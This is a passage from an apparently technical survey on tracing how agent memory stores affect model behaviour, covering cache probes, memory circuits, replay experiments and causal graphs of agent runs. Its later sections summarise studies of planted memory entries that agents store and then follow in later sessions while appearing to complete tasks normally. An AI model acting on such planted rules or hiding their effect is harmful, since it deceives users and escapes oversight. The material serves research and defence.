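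The passcode was irrelevant to the mathematics, so its presence in the cache doesn't show that the model uses it. The restart experiment shows that something in the cache affects the answers, but doesn't identify it. To test whether information from the deleted blocks affects the answers, a researcher could take two runs with identical summaries but different deleted blocks, swap the summaries' keys and values, and check whether the later answers change accordingly.

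### When the cache is the only copy

Reading activations has its clearest advantage over reading text when the cached activations are themselves the stored state. Here, a probe on the cache does better than chance at identifying the passcode, while someone who reads the prompt and all the summaries can only guess. In the comparisons with file locks, injected instructions and retrieved documents, a reader of the text did about as well as the probe or better.

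That advantage disappears if anyone has kept the deleted blocks. A complete log shows all five digits, and a researcher who also had the weights and a record of the deletions could recompute the whole cache. Other designs never produce a readable summary. Kontonis and colleagues describe methods that compress a block of reasoning into a few special tokens whose keys and values hold the content, which they note makes the stored state uninterpretable as text. If the original block is gone, a researcher can look for its content only in the cache.

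MEMENTO demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't pass activations between calls, because it deletes its blocks within a single call. A server could pass them by saving the edited cache and loading it for the next request. An ordinary prompt cache wouldn't work, because it looks up entries by their text, and the same summary could have different keys and values depending on the deleted block. Kontonis and colleagues had to switch off this kind of caching whenever they deleted blocks.

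An auditor of such a system would need the saved cache as well as the transcript. Qwen3-8B's cache takes up 144 kilobytes per token, so the cache for a 194-token summary, which is less than a page of text, is about 28 megabytes.

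## What happens inside the model when it writes, updates and reads a memory?

Most memory stores keep ordinary text, so an entry doesn't include the activations from the call that wrote it. But in many systems, a language model generates each entry, determines whether to remove older ones, and later uses retrieved entries to produce answers. A researcher can examine the model's activations during each of these calls.

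### Three operations

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a memory system with three operations:

1. Write. After each exchange of messages, a model receives the two messages, a summary of the conversation so far and the ten messages before them. It extracts the facts worth keeping.
2. Update. For each new fact, the software fetches the ten most similar entries from the store. The model compares them with the fact and chooses to add it, update an entry, delete an entry or do nothing.
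3. Read. When a question arrives, the software searches the store and a model answers from the entries it receives.

*MemFactory* (2026), a framework for training memory systems, includes the same four choices. Updating memory can lose information even when the model makes a sensible choice. In the pseudocode by Chhikara and colleagues, "update" replaces the old entry with the new fact if the new fact contains more information. "Delete" removes the entry that the new fact contradicts but, taken literally, doesn't store the new fact.

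A study of memory circuits, first released in May 2026 and later revised, gives a case in which a preference for hiking overwrites a fact about the user's car. With invented wording, the calls might look like this:

| Call | What the model receives | What it outputs | Entry 17 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, Monday | A message that mentions the user's blue Volvo | "User drives a blue Volvo" | User drives a blue Volvo |
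| Write, Thursday | A message about plans for the weekend | "User likes hiking" | User drives a blue Volvo |
| Update, Thursday | The old entry and the new fact | "Update" | User likes hiking |
| Read, Friday | "User likes hiking" and a question about the user's car | A guess, or that it doesn't know | User likes hiking |

The two facts don't conflict, so the model should have added the second one. It had to compare them because the search in the study's version of mem0 returns the five nearest entries, however dissimilar, and in a small store the Volvo may well be among them. Both write calls were correct, and the read call may have done as well as it could with its input. No step produced an error message. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, scores extraction, updating and answering separately because a wrong final answer doesn't show which of them failed.

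### Finding a circuit for each operation

The memory-circuit study looked for the components behind each operation in four Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It used transcoders, the sparse approximations of MLPs on which circuit tracing relies. A transcoder receives the MLP's input h, encodes it as a long vector z in which most entries are zero, and predicts the MLP's output from z:

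z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a simple nonlinear function, and the matrices W and vectors b are learned in training. Each entry of z is a feature, and every layer of the Qwen-3 models has 163,840 of them. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the models had the same most probable next token as the originals on at least 97% of prompts.

For each operation and model size, the researchers traced 200 prompts on which the operation had succeeded. They counted which features contributed to the next token again and again across 70% of these prompts, and selected the ten most frequent. On the remaining 60 prompts they set those ten features to zero and measured the average change Δp in the probability of the model's preferred token. They did the same with random features from the same layers. The causal gap is the difference:

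gap = |Δp(selected features) − Δp(random features)|

For the update operation in the 0.6B model, removing the selected features lowered the probability by 0.209, while removing random ones raised it by 0.050. The gap is 0.259 (95% confidence interval 0.198 to 0.321).

| Model | Write | Update | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 (not significant) | 0.259 | 0.012 (not significant) |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
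| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In both model families, the smallest model has a clear circuit for updating and little or nothing for writing and reading. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced mem0's prompts with those of A-MEM, a system whose entries are linked notes with keywords and tags. They conclude that small models can route memory decisions before they can reliably extract facts or answer from them. If that is right, a small model could produce confident "update" and "delete" commands about facts it had extracted badly.

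The sizes of the gaps are harder to interpret than their order. The 0.6B and 14B models had sparser transcoders than the 4B and 8B models, and when the researchers swapped the transcoder in Gemma-3 4B, its gap for writing fell from 0.29 to 0.20. A small gap can also mean the computation is spread over many features. The researchers explain the 14B model's gap of 0.048 this way, which seems more plausible than the largest model being the worst at updating.

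### What "no detectable signal" means

The 0.6B model does write memories. With this model, the full mem0 pipeline stored the correct fact in 54.0% of cases, compared with 90.0% for the 8B model, and answered 34.0% of the questions correctly. The researchers traced circuits only on prompts where the operation had succeeded. The gap of 0.004 therefore comes from cases in which the model extracted the fact correctly, and in those cases its ten most frequent features made no more difference than random ones.

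Attention offers a possible explanation. Transcoders replace only the MLPs, and the researchers held the attention patterns fixed at their original values during each intervention, so changing a feature could not alter which earlier tokens a later position attended to. Writing "User drives a blue Volvo" is mostly copying words from a message, and answering a question about the car is mostly copying them from an entry. Attention copies information between positions, so a small model could do much of this work in components that the method leaves out. Choosing between "add" and "update" requires comparing two texts, which may depend more on the MLPs.

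Nobody has shown that the 0.6B model works this way. A researcher could test this by patching the outputs of attention heads on the same prompts and checking whether a causal gap appears for writing. Training also matters. *MemReader* (2026) reports that a 0.6B model trained specifically for extraction matched or surpassed GPT-4o-mini's quality, so small size alone doesn't prevent a model from writing good entries.

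### The hub that writing and reading share

In the 8B model, the features for writing and reading come together at layer 34 of 36, in a cluster the researchers call a hub. For reading, removing the hub lowered the probability of the answer about 47 times as much as removing a random feature from the same layer. The 4B model has a similar cluster at layer 35, the 14B model around layers 37 to 39 of 40, and Gemma-3 4B at layer 31.

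The overlap between the operations is modest. Judging by the reported similarity scores, writing and reading share six of their top 30 features in the 8B model, while reading and updating share five. In the 0.6B model, where no hub exists, writing and reading share seven. Better evidence for a shared hub is that specific features in layer 34 appear in both writing and reading but not in mem0's update circuit. One of them also appears in all of A-MEM's operations, including its update step, which involves some extraction because it has to rewrite the descriptions of older notes.

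To test whether the hub for writing and reading holds the remembered fact, the researchers copied the activations of ten hub features from one reading prompt into another at the last token. In the 8B model, this changed the preferred token in 110 of 200 cases, and copying control features changed none. But the model never switched to the answer from the first prompt. For example, with hub activations from a prompt about a Volvo, a model answering a question about someone's job might lose its answer, but it would not say "Volvo". The hub seems to affect how the model uses the text in its prompt, and not to contain the fact in a form that can be moved. The same test changed only 10 of 200 predictions in the 14B model and none in the 4B model.

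Another experiment measured reliance on a stored entry. For 200 general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, the researchers recorded the hub's activations z with a correct entry, with a false entry and with no entry, and computed the direction

d = ½(z_correct + z_false) − z_none

They then gave the model false entries and added multiples of d to the hub. In the 14B model, subtracting 2d moved the answer 0.84 in log-probability away from the entry and towards the model's own knowledge, and adding 2d moved it 0.40 the other way. In the 4B model, shifting the hub along d in either direction made the model follow the entry less.

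The direction d averages over correct and false entries, so it represents the presence of an entry and not its truth. A monitor that read d at answer time could show that the model was relying on its memory, but the reading might be just as strong for a false memory.

The researchers argue that the base model already has the hub for using any text in the context, and that the memory format adds its own control direction. The first claim is better supported. The same cluster was active when they presented the same facts without a memory heading, and the directions from the two formats had a cosine similarity of 0.74, against 0.94 between two halves of the memory prompts. The steering results are less consistent. Adding the memory direction once reduced reliance on the entry by 2.30 in this comparison, but adding it once in the 8B model had increased reliance by 0.10 in the general-knowledge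 test.

### Which operation failed?

The researchers also used the circuits to diagnose failures. They ran the full mem0 pipeline with Qwen-3 8B on 500 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of conversations over many sessions, and collected 193 wrong answers. Each operation had a bank of 30 characteristic features. For each wrong answer, they set one bank at a time to zero, measured how much the probability of the model's output fell, and attributed the error to the operation whose bank had the largest effect.

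The diagnostic identified the right operation in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a strong language model that judged the trace and 67.4% for a supervised probe on hidden states. Unlike the probe, the diagnostic needs no labelled failures for training. It got only six more of the 193 cases right than the judge did (147 against 141), which is probably within sampling noise. In the earlier comparisons with file locks and injected instructions, a competent reader of the text also did about as well as the activation method.

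Accuracy also varied with the model's size, the benchmark and the number of entries the search returned. It was 57.1% for the 4B model and 70.4% for the 14B model. The 8B model's accuracy was 68.3% and 72.5% on two other benchmarks. When the researchers changed the number of entries returned for updating or reading from five to one, three or ten, accuracy was between 65.4% and 75.2%.

The correct labels came mostly from the store. A failure counted as a writing failure if the right fact never reached the store, and as a reading failure if the fact was there but the answer was wrong. For facts that an update had corrupted, a language model assigned the label, and it agreed with human annotators on 84% of a sample. Someone with the store's history and the right answer could therefore sort most failures without reading activations. The diagnostic is more useful when the history is gone or nobody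 has recorded the right fact, although someone must still notice that the answer was wrong.

Knowing which operation failed helps with repairs. The study paired each kind of failure with a remedy, such as prompting the model to extract again or using a fixed rule to delete a mistaken update. Applying these remedies only to the cases the diagnostic flagged raised the share of correct facts in the store by 5 to 8 percentage points. Amplifying the circuits in every case raised it by about 3 points in the 8B model and was unreliable at other sizes. In the 4B model, multiplying the features by five cut the share from 83.8% to 21.8%, while multiplying them by ten gave 86.6%.

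### What the short prompts leave out

The researchers traced each operation in isolation, using prompts of 45 to 65 tokens with written reasoning switched off. Every prompt ends just before the first word that matters. In the prompts for writing, the model is given "User" and must supply the next token, which would be "drives" in the example. The traced circuit explains that token, but the error in a false entry may come several tokens later, at the make of the car.

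The traced update prompt contains one old entry and one new fact. Chhikara and colleagues give their model ten entries at once, and a real conversation may correct the same fact several times. The model might also use attention differently on a longer prompt.

More importantly, no prompt covers the whole path from Monday to Friday. Writing, updating and reading a memory are separate calls to the model, and the software between them writes to a database, computes embeddings and searches. Features common to writing and reading show that the model uses some of the same machinery for both. They don't show which call produced a particular entry, and finding the hub active on Friday is no evidence about what the model did on Monday.

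### What the answering call does not contain

On Friday, the context contains a question about the user's car and an entry about hiking. The context, and therefore the activations, would be the same if the user had never mentioned a car, so no reading of the activations can show that the store once held the answer. The mistake is visible in the text of Thursday's update call, which contains the two facts and the word "update". Activations from that call might also show why the model made the mistake, for example whether it took both facts to be about how the user spends weekends.

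False entries raise the same difficulty. Suppose a store contains "User is allergic to penicillin". The user may have said so, the model may have misread a remark about a relative, or a web page may have included a sentence meant to end up in the store. Let O be the origin of the entry and m its text. If nothing else in the answering context depends on O, then

I(O; h) ≤ I(O; m)

The activations contain no more information about the entry's origin than its words do. If all three origins were equally likely to produce the same sentence, the activations contain zero bits of information about which one produced it.

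Reading the activations can show how the model uses the entry. It may reveal whether the model relied on the allergy or overlooked it when recommending a drug. It may also show that the model represents an entry as doubtful when it contradicts general knowledge or another entry in the context. But general knowledge doesn't include this user's allergies, so the model has nothing to compare a plausible false entry with.

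A memory's origin can be lost before the last write. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, includes a prompt for consolidating memories that supplies only the existing entries and the memories captured in the current session, not the dialogue. The model that writes the final entry never reads the user's words, so a recording of that call would not contain them. In *Uni-Mem* (2026), the update tool replaces an entry's text and embedding but keeps its identifier. If a log records only that the agent retrieved entry 17, the entry could be about the Volvo or hiking, depending on the date.

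Du points out that what an agent stores shapes its later decisions, which determine what it stores next, so one bad write can affect many later steps. If the agent books a mountain hut because of the hiking entry and then saves the booking, the store contains a second entry that seems to confirm the first.

### Keeping the history outside the model

Ordinary software can keep the information that the answering call lacks. Mem0's record of changes stores the old text, the new text, the type of change and the conversation that led to it. For entry 17, these would be the Volvo, the hiking preference, the word "update" and Thursday's message. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a similar record for a service in which one memory can combine information from several requests and sources. Each revision is a snapshot of the memory. For generated memories, it also includes what the model extracted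 before that information was merged with the existing text.

With such a record, a researcher can identify which call to examine. If she also has the weights and the exact prompt, she can rerun the update call and read its activations. The record identifies the text the model had when it wrote an entry, but it doesn't establish that the entry is true, since the user may have been wrong or the conversation may have included a forged document.

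Mem0 has since removed the step that went wrong in the hiking example. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that overwriting sometimes erased key information and that deletions sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The new version uses one model call that only adds entries. When a fact changes, it keeps the old entry and adds the new one, according to Mem0's upgrade guide. The memory-circuit study therefore describes Mem0's earlier design, though other systems still update and delete entries.

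The company reports that its score on LongMemEval rose from 67.8 to 94.4. It ran these tests itself, on its paid service. It also changed the search at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from no longer overwriting memories. The new version also gives more weight to what the agent says. If an agent states that it has booked a flight for March 3, the system stores this as a fact with the same weight as the user's own statements, even if the booking failed.

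Keeping both facts makes activations more useful at answer time if the search returns both. If a user moved from New York to San Francisco, the model receives both cities, and a researcher can patch one entry at a time to find which one the answer depends on. Choosing the correct fact is still hard. On the BEAM benchmark, Mem0 reports a score of 35.7 for resolving contradictions in histories of one million tokens and 32.5 in histories of ten million.

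## How can the effect of a memory on later sessions be traced?

Patching one entry at a time can show which memory an answer depends on, but only within a single call. To measure how an entry affected a whole session, a researcher has to run the session again without that entry in the store and compare the results.

### From the entry's source to the replay

Suppose an agent that plans trips saved "User likes hiking" in March. In June the user asks for help with a free weekend, and the agent reserves a mountain hut. A researcher who wants to know whether the March entry caused the reservation would go through five steps:

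1. Record each entry's source and revisions, as some memory services already do.
2. Save a snapshot of the store just before the June session, together with the search index, the agent's files, the standing instructions, the model version and the sampling settings.
3. Log what the search returned and what text reached the context, since the scaffold may shorten a long entry.
4. Restore the snapshot and replay the session with the entry present, removed, and altered, for example to "User likes museums".
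5. Repeat each version many times, because sampling can produce different actions from the same context.

The altered version tests whether the entry's content matters, not just the presence of extra text. An unrelated entry of the same length is another useful comparison. Models can also carry state forward through their own outputs, so the snapshot should include the agent's earlier replies if the scaffold can load them again.

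A researcher can remove an entry from the store or only from the context. If she deletes it from the store and repeats the search, another entry may take its place among the results. The replay then measures the combined effect of losing one entry and gaining another, as would happen if the user deleted the memory. If she removes the entry from the context and keeps the other results fixed, she measures the effect of that text alone.

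The measured effect also depends on when the entry is removed. Deleting it from the June snapshot leaves in place any later entries that it led to, such as a saved hut booking. To include these indirect effects, the researcher has to go back to March and replay every session since without the entry, which takes more compute and adds more randomness.

Replays also become less faithful as they get longer. If the agent proposes a museum instead of a hut, the user's recorded reply, "Yes, book the hut", no longer makes sense. A resettable sandbox largely solves this problem for coding agents. For a conversation, the researcher has to simulate the user or stop the replay at the first decision that matters.

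### Two copies of one memory

Now suppose the store contains two entries that amount to the same thing: A, "User likes hiking", and B, "User enjoys walking in the mountains". The researcher replays the June session with each combination and counts how often the agent reserves a hut:

| Entries in the store | Runs in which the agent reserves a hut |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| A only | 60% |
| B only | 60% |
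| Neither | 10% |

Removing either entry alone does not change the rate, but removing both lowers it by 50 percentage points. A researcher who tested the entries one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide this total between the entries. An entry's Shapley value is the average increase from adding it, taken over every order in which one could add the entries. Adding A to an empty store raises the rate from 10% to 60%, while adding A after B leaves it at 60%. The value of A is therefore

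φ(A) = ½ (60 − 10) + ½ (60 − 60) = 25 points

and B also gets 25. The values always add up to the total effect, but they don't predict what a deletion will do. Deleting one entry lowers the rate by 0 points and deleting both lowers it by 50. The values also depend on the number of copies. With five interchangeable entries, each would get only 10 points, so a store full of duplicates can make every entry look unimportant.

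The measured rates are uncertain because each comes from a limited number of runs. With n runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₀ is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

With 200 runs per condition and rates of 60% and 10%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 8 points around the 50-point difference. With 20 runs per condition, the interval would be plus or minus 25 points. An experiment of that size would still detect this effect but would miss most smaller ones.

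The number of runs grows quickly with the number of entries. Two entries have four combinations, or 800 runs, but ten entries have 1,024 combinations, or more than 200,000 runs. The researcher can reduce this number by grouping entries with similar meanings and removing each group as a whole. She also has to allow for chance findings. If she tests 100 entries that have no effect, about five of the 95% intervals will exclude zero.

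### Summaries that outlive a deleted original

Memory can contain duplicates even when an agent saves each fact only once. Many systems store both a user's messages and a summary of them, so deleting a message can leave its content in the summary.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested how often an agent could still reveal information after it was deleted from memory. They inserted random codes into users' messages in existing conversations, let a memory system process them, applied different kinds of deletion, and then tried to get the agent to repeat the codes. When the system stored only the raw messages, Gemma 3 12B revealed the code in 79% of cases before deletion and in none afterwards. When the system also extracted key facts, the code could be recovered from the extracted copy in 21% of cases, whether or not the raw text was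 deleted. GPT-4o-mini gave similar results (20% without deletion and 22% with it).

The rate was only about 20%, apparently because most of the extracted facts already lacked the code. Three kinds of deletion reduced the rate to zero: summarising the cleaned conversation again, removing the code from every copy, and replacing the code everywhere with a redaction marker.

These figures come from only 50 test cases. The codes had billions of possible values, so an agent that repeats one must have had access to a copy. But a test for exact codes can't detect a paraphrase. If a user deletes "I'm seeing a cardiologist on Tuesday" and the store still contains "User has a heart condition", a search for the original words won't find the remaining memory.

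A replay has the same weakness. If the researcher removes a message but not its summary, both conditions still contain the information, as they did when she removed only one of the hiking entries. The record of sources from step 1 should therefore also list every entry that the system derived from another.

### Entries that reach the agent but change nothing

Replaying every session hundreds of times often takes too much computation. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) tried to learn as much as possible from completed runs. A coding agent worked through 500 programming tasks in a fixed order, so that memories from earlier tasks could reach later ones. The researchers tested four configurations of three memory systems and ran the sequence four times with each, for 8,000 episodes in total. MemGovern used a fixed collection of notes, while Mem0 and a system from Tencent wrote new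 memories as they went.

A language model then judged each entry that had reached the agent on five separate questions:

- Relevance: does the entry apply to the task?
- Accuracy: does the evidence in the run confirm or contradict it?
- Novelty: does it add anything to what the agent could already see?
- Influence: did the agent act on it?
- Effect: did those actions help or do harm?

The ratings record distinctions that a simpler log would not. If a memory advises running the tests and the agent runs them, that is weak evidence of influence, because a coding agent would probably have run them anyway. The judge therefore had to find a specific detail in the action that came from the entry and from nothing else in the context. The judge also followed each episode to the end, because in 51.8% of the cases where the agent acted on an entry, the agent did so only at a later step.

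On average, between 71.5% and 98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant, depending on the configuration. Of the relevant ones, 51% to 80% went unused. The agent acted on only 714 entries. Of these, 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 made no difference, and the judge couldn't determine the effect of the other 213. Ten entries contradicted the evidence but still moved the task forward, for instance because testing a wrong fix revealed the real cause of a bug.

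Xu and colleagues also traced entries to their origin. All 194 helpful Mem0 entries, and 138 of the 143 from Tencent's system, came from earlier tasks in the same run. About 22% of the entries with a known source came from tasks the agent had failed, so a rule that keeps only memories of successful sessions would have discarded them.

Almost none of these effects showed up in the final results. Every configuration solved between 72.7% and 73.4% of the tasks, compared with 73.0% without memory. The agent still failed the task in 89 of the 383 episodes where a memory helped, and still succeeded in 5 of the 16 where a memory did harm.

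The study also shows that a single comparison can mislead. In 71 episodes, the agent with memory solved a task that it had failed in all four runs without memory, but in 64 of these episodes it had not acted on any memory entry. Chance probably explains most of these successes, because even between two runs without memory, each solved about 18 tasks that the other failed.

Xu and colleagues did not replay any sessions, and they say the ratings describe observed behaviour, not what would have happened otherwise. An agent might have found the same fix one step later without the memory. Xu and colleagues cite three other systems that do change the context: one estimates Shapley-style contributions, one deletes an entry and has the model answer again, and one randomly varies what the search returns.

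### The same task with a wrong memory

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, ran web agents on the same tasks with and without a memory. They wrote or reviewed the memories and inserted them during a single episode, so their study tests how an agent uses a memory but not how one session affects another. Repeated runs were nearly identical because the agents always chose the most probable token, so a change in the memory was the only important difference between two runs.

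Qwen3.5-27B completed 22.5% of 231 tasks built for the study when it had no memory. A plausible but wrong memory, visible at every step, lowered this rate by 21.2 points, while a memory about a different task changed it by 1.3 points. The harm therefore came from the memory's content, not from the extra text.

The researchers then varied two factors at once on 32 tasks. The wrong memory appeared either alone or together with three similar memories from other tasks, and the buttons and fields it mentioned either existed on the page or did not. The table shows how often the agent completed the task:

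| Memories in the context | Do the buttons and fields exist? | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong memory alone | Yes | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| The wrong memory alone | No | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| The wrong memory and three others | Yes | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| The wrong memory and three others | No | 62.5% | 50.0% |

Without any memory, Qwen3.5-27B completed 65.6% of these tasks. Its success rate was 29.7 percentage points lower when the buttons and fields existed than when they didn't (95% interval 13.8 to 45.1), and 20.3 points lower when the memory appeared alone than when it didn't (4.7 to 35.4), with each effect averaged over the other factor. For Gemma, only the effect of the buttons and fields was clearly different from zero. Chen, Bai and Yuille take this as evidence that the stages of memory use multiply, but the two effects on Qwen3.5-27B are nearly additive in percentage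 points.

A memory has no fixed effect. The same wrong entry lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 53 points in one condition and 3 in another. The result of a replay from the June snapshot may not hold in July, because the search may return different neighbours or a website may have changed its buttons. The memory's placement can also matter. Moving a helpful memory from the standing instructions to the end of each page description cut Qwen3.5-27B's gain from 30.7 points to 14.7, while moving a wrong memory hardly changed the harm it did.

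Recovery is the agent's return to a normal course after a memory has led it astray. The factorial experiment did not vary recovery, and the researchers examined it separately by comparing each run with its counterpart without memory. With the wrong memory present throughout, the three models returned to actions similar to those of the counterpart in 45% to 61% of the runs but completed only 1.3% of the tasks. Part of this gap arises because the runs without memory succeeded only 11% to 23% of the time, so returning to their course did not guarantee success. But an agent that seems to be back on track may also have already done damage, such as submitting the wrong form, so a replay should measure the final state as well as the actions.

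### Effects that last through other sessions

Studies of planted memories come closest to following an entry from one session to another. *Hidden in Memory* reports that assistants stored planted entries up to 99.8% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi-K2.6. Once stored, an entry led to the intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models, on 288 cases. A new session began with an ordinary task, such as summarising an expense, after the planted content was gone. If the agent had kept the planted rule in memory, it followed that rule in 59% to 76% of the later sessions. In 56% of these sessions, on average, it followed the rule, completed the task and showed no sign of anything unusual, so someone who checked only whether the task was done would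 have missed them.

These percentages count only the attempts in which the agent kept the rule. OpenClaw with GPT-5 kept it in 480 of 576 attempts and followed it in 360, which is 75% of those 480 but 62.5% of all attempts.

To find out how long the effect lasts, the researchers saved snapshots after zero, two and four unrelated sessions, then gave Claude Code the same task from each. This is close to the replay procedure, and only the number of intervening sessions was meant to differ. Among the cases where the agent had initially kept the rule, the share in which the rule was followed fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

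The averages combine changes in both directions. In nine cases with each model, the agent followed the rule at first but not after four sessions, while in three it did the reverse. Four unrelated sessions should not make an agent more likely to follow an old rule, so some of these changes are probably sampling noise. Repeating each case many times would show how much of the decline is real.

Wang, Feng and colleagues warn that their main results do not isolate the effect of memory. The later session ran only if the agent had kept the rule, and files other than memories could also carry over. In a separate experiment with a clean comparison, the agent made the planted choice in 2.5% of cases without planted content and in 40% or more with it. Six of the choices in each planted condition came from runs where the check had found no stored rule. Either the check missed a stored rule or the information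 arrived by another route, which is a good reason to include more than the memory store in a snapshot.

### A restored prompt with an old memory

One might hope to undo a change in an agent's behaviour by restoring its original instructions. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether this works when the agent keeps its memory. The pilot study gave two models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ten workplace security tasks under four conditions:

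- the original self-description, which acknowledged uncertainty, and no memory
- an edited self-description, which favoured direct answers with few caveats, and no memory
- the edited self-description and 50 memory items
- the original self-description, now restored, and the same 50 items

With three random seeds per task, this produced 240 responses. Tallam measured how far each response was from the one under the original conditions, using the distance between their text embeddings, and computed a ratio for each task and seed:

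H = distance after restoring the description / distance before restoring it

A ratio of 0 would mean the agent had returned completely to its original behaviour, and a ratio of 1 would mean restoring the description had made no difference. The ratio averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

This could mean that the memory preserved the edited behaviour, or that adding any 50 items to the context changes a response, whatever the self-description was before. Tallam points out that the pilot can't separate these explanations, because no condition both restores the description and clears the memory.

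The way the items were made seems to favour the explanation that any added text would have had this effect. They were a fixed set of short technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks and not written by any tested model, so they could not contain anything the agent had learned under the edited description. They may simply have encouraged short answers, since GPT-4o-mini's responses averaged 1,580 characters under the original conditions and 575 with the description restored and the items present.

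A planned follow-up adds the missing condition. But the providers keep nothing between calls, so an agent with the original description and an empty memory receives the same input as in the first condition. The comparison can show that the 50 items change the responses, but not that the items carry over the edited behaviour. A stronger test would have the agent build one memory under each description from the same conversations, then compare the effects of the two memories under the original description.

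An earlier experiment by Tallam did let the agent decide what to store. A second model scored how strongly the responses showed the edited style, and about two-thirds of the change (0.68) remained after the restoration. But the experiment tested one model on five tasks, and the users in the stored conversations had repeatedly asked for speed and confidence. The agent may have been following those requests, which it might have stored under either description.

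### What activations could add at the moment of use

Replays measure how much an entry changes behaviour, but reveal little about how it does so. If removing an entry changes nothing, activations from the call that made the decision might show whether the model ignored the entry, judged it irrelevant or had a second copy of it.

Patching would be particularly useful for duplicates. With both hiking entries in the context, the researcher could replace the activations over A with those from a replay in which A mentions museums, and then do the same for B. If only the change to A has an effect, the model was relying on A in this run and would have used B without it. If neither change has an effect alone but both together do, either copy is enough. Replays with altered text can also distinguish these cases, but patching can show at which layers and positions the model combines the two entries.

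Activations might also reduce the number of replays needed. A researcher could measure the true effect of a few hundred entries by replaying sessions without them, then train a probe to predict those effects from the model's activations at the moment of decision. If the probe worked on new entries and new sessions, it could identify which entries to test with a full replay. The obvious alternative to the probe is a language model that reads the same text, such as Xu and colleagues' judge.

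The cross-session experiments by Wang, Feng and colleagues and by Tallam relied on text, actions and outcomes, and so did Xu and colleagues' analysis of recorded runs. The memory-circuit study read and changed activations, including a direction that tracks reliance on a stored entry, but it tested each operation on short, separate prompts. None of these four studies combined activation readings with replays across sessions. An open model with a saved store would be enough to try this. A researcher could replay the June session with and without the hiking entry, steer the model away from relying on the entry in the runs that contain it, and check whether the rate of hut reservations falls from 60% towards 10%.

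## How can readings from separate calls be joined into an account of a whole run?

To combine activation readings with replays, a researcher needs to know how each call affected later ones. A record of every pass in a run contains this information but doesn't identify which text, file or variable carried a mistake from one step to another.

### A run as a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each event and an arrow from A to B if A directly affects B. In an agent's run, the nodes are model calls and program executions, and the arrows are the texts, files and variables that pass between them. Each node v computes its output from the outputs of its parents, pa(v), which are the nodes with arrows into it:

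v = f_v(pa(v), u_v)

The function f_v is the language model if the node is a call and ordinary code if it is a program. The term u_v covers random sampling, the clock and anything else from outside the run. Statisticians call a set of such equations a structural causal model. An intervention replaces one node's output with a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on it.

Activations exist only inside the call nodes, where they can show how a call turned its input into its output. Logs record what passed along the arrows, and replays measure how a change at one node affects later nodes.

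If every call receives the whole conversation so far, each call can affect every later one. That gives 10 possible connections among five calls and about 12.5 million among 5,000. Most of these probably make no difference, but the ones that matter can link calls that are far apart. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of an agent's behaviour, reports that the evidence often originates far from the behaviour it explains.

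### Five calls and a wrong payment

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoices for May. The scaffold gives each call a fresh context that contains only the items in the table:

| Step | What it receives | What it produces | How a researcher could examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | The request | A search query | Read the query |
| Search | The query | A folder of 12 invoices and a list of their names | Check the search log |
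| Call 2 | The request and the list of names | A script that adds up the amounts | Read activations, and rerun the call with other names |
| Script | The 12 invoices | A total of €18,400 | Rerun it on the saved files |
| Call 3 | The request and the total | A payment proposal | Rerun the call with a different total |
| Call 4, by a checking model | The proposal and a limit of €20,000 | An approval | Check what its context left out |
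| Call 5 | The proposal and the approval | A payment order for €18,400 | Compare the order with the proposal |

The folder contains invoice 107 and a corrected version of it. The script counted both, so the company paid €3,200 too much.

The logs show that the amount in the order came from the proposal, which took it from the script. When the researcher reruns the script without the original invoice, it prints €15,200. She then gives call 3 this total and reruns the last three calls. If the agent now pays €15,200, the script's original total explains the overpayment, and she has found this without reading any activations.

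Activations could help explain the script. The list in call 2 contained the names "invoice-107.pdf" and "invoice-107-corrected.pdf", so the model could have inferred that one replaced the other. The researcher can rename the second file "invoice-113.pdf" and check whether the model writes a different script. If the script stays the same, a verbaliser might indicate whether the model overlooked the word "corrected" or recognised a correction and added up both files anyway.

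In call 4, however, the checking model received only an amount and a limit, so no reading of its activations could reveal the duplicate. It approved the payment because the graph has no arrow from the list of names to the check.

### Measuring an effect across several calls

The graph can also reduce the number of full replays. Let A mean that the list marks the original invoice as superseded, B that the script leaves this invoice out, and C that the agent pays the correct amount. If B screens off A from C, the effect of A on C is the product of two smaller effects:

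P(C | A) − P(C | not A) = [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × [P(C | B) − P(C | not B)]

Suppose marking the invoice raises the share of correct scripts from 20% to 80%, and a correct script raises the share of correct payments from 0% to 90%. Marking the invoice then raises the share of correct payments by 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percentage points. The researcher can measure the two effects separately, without rerunning all five calls together.

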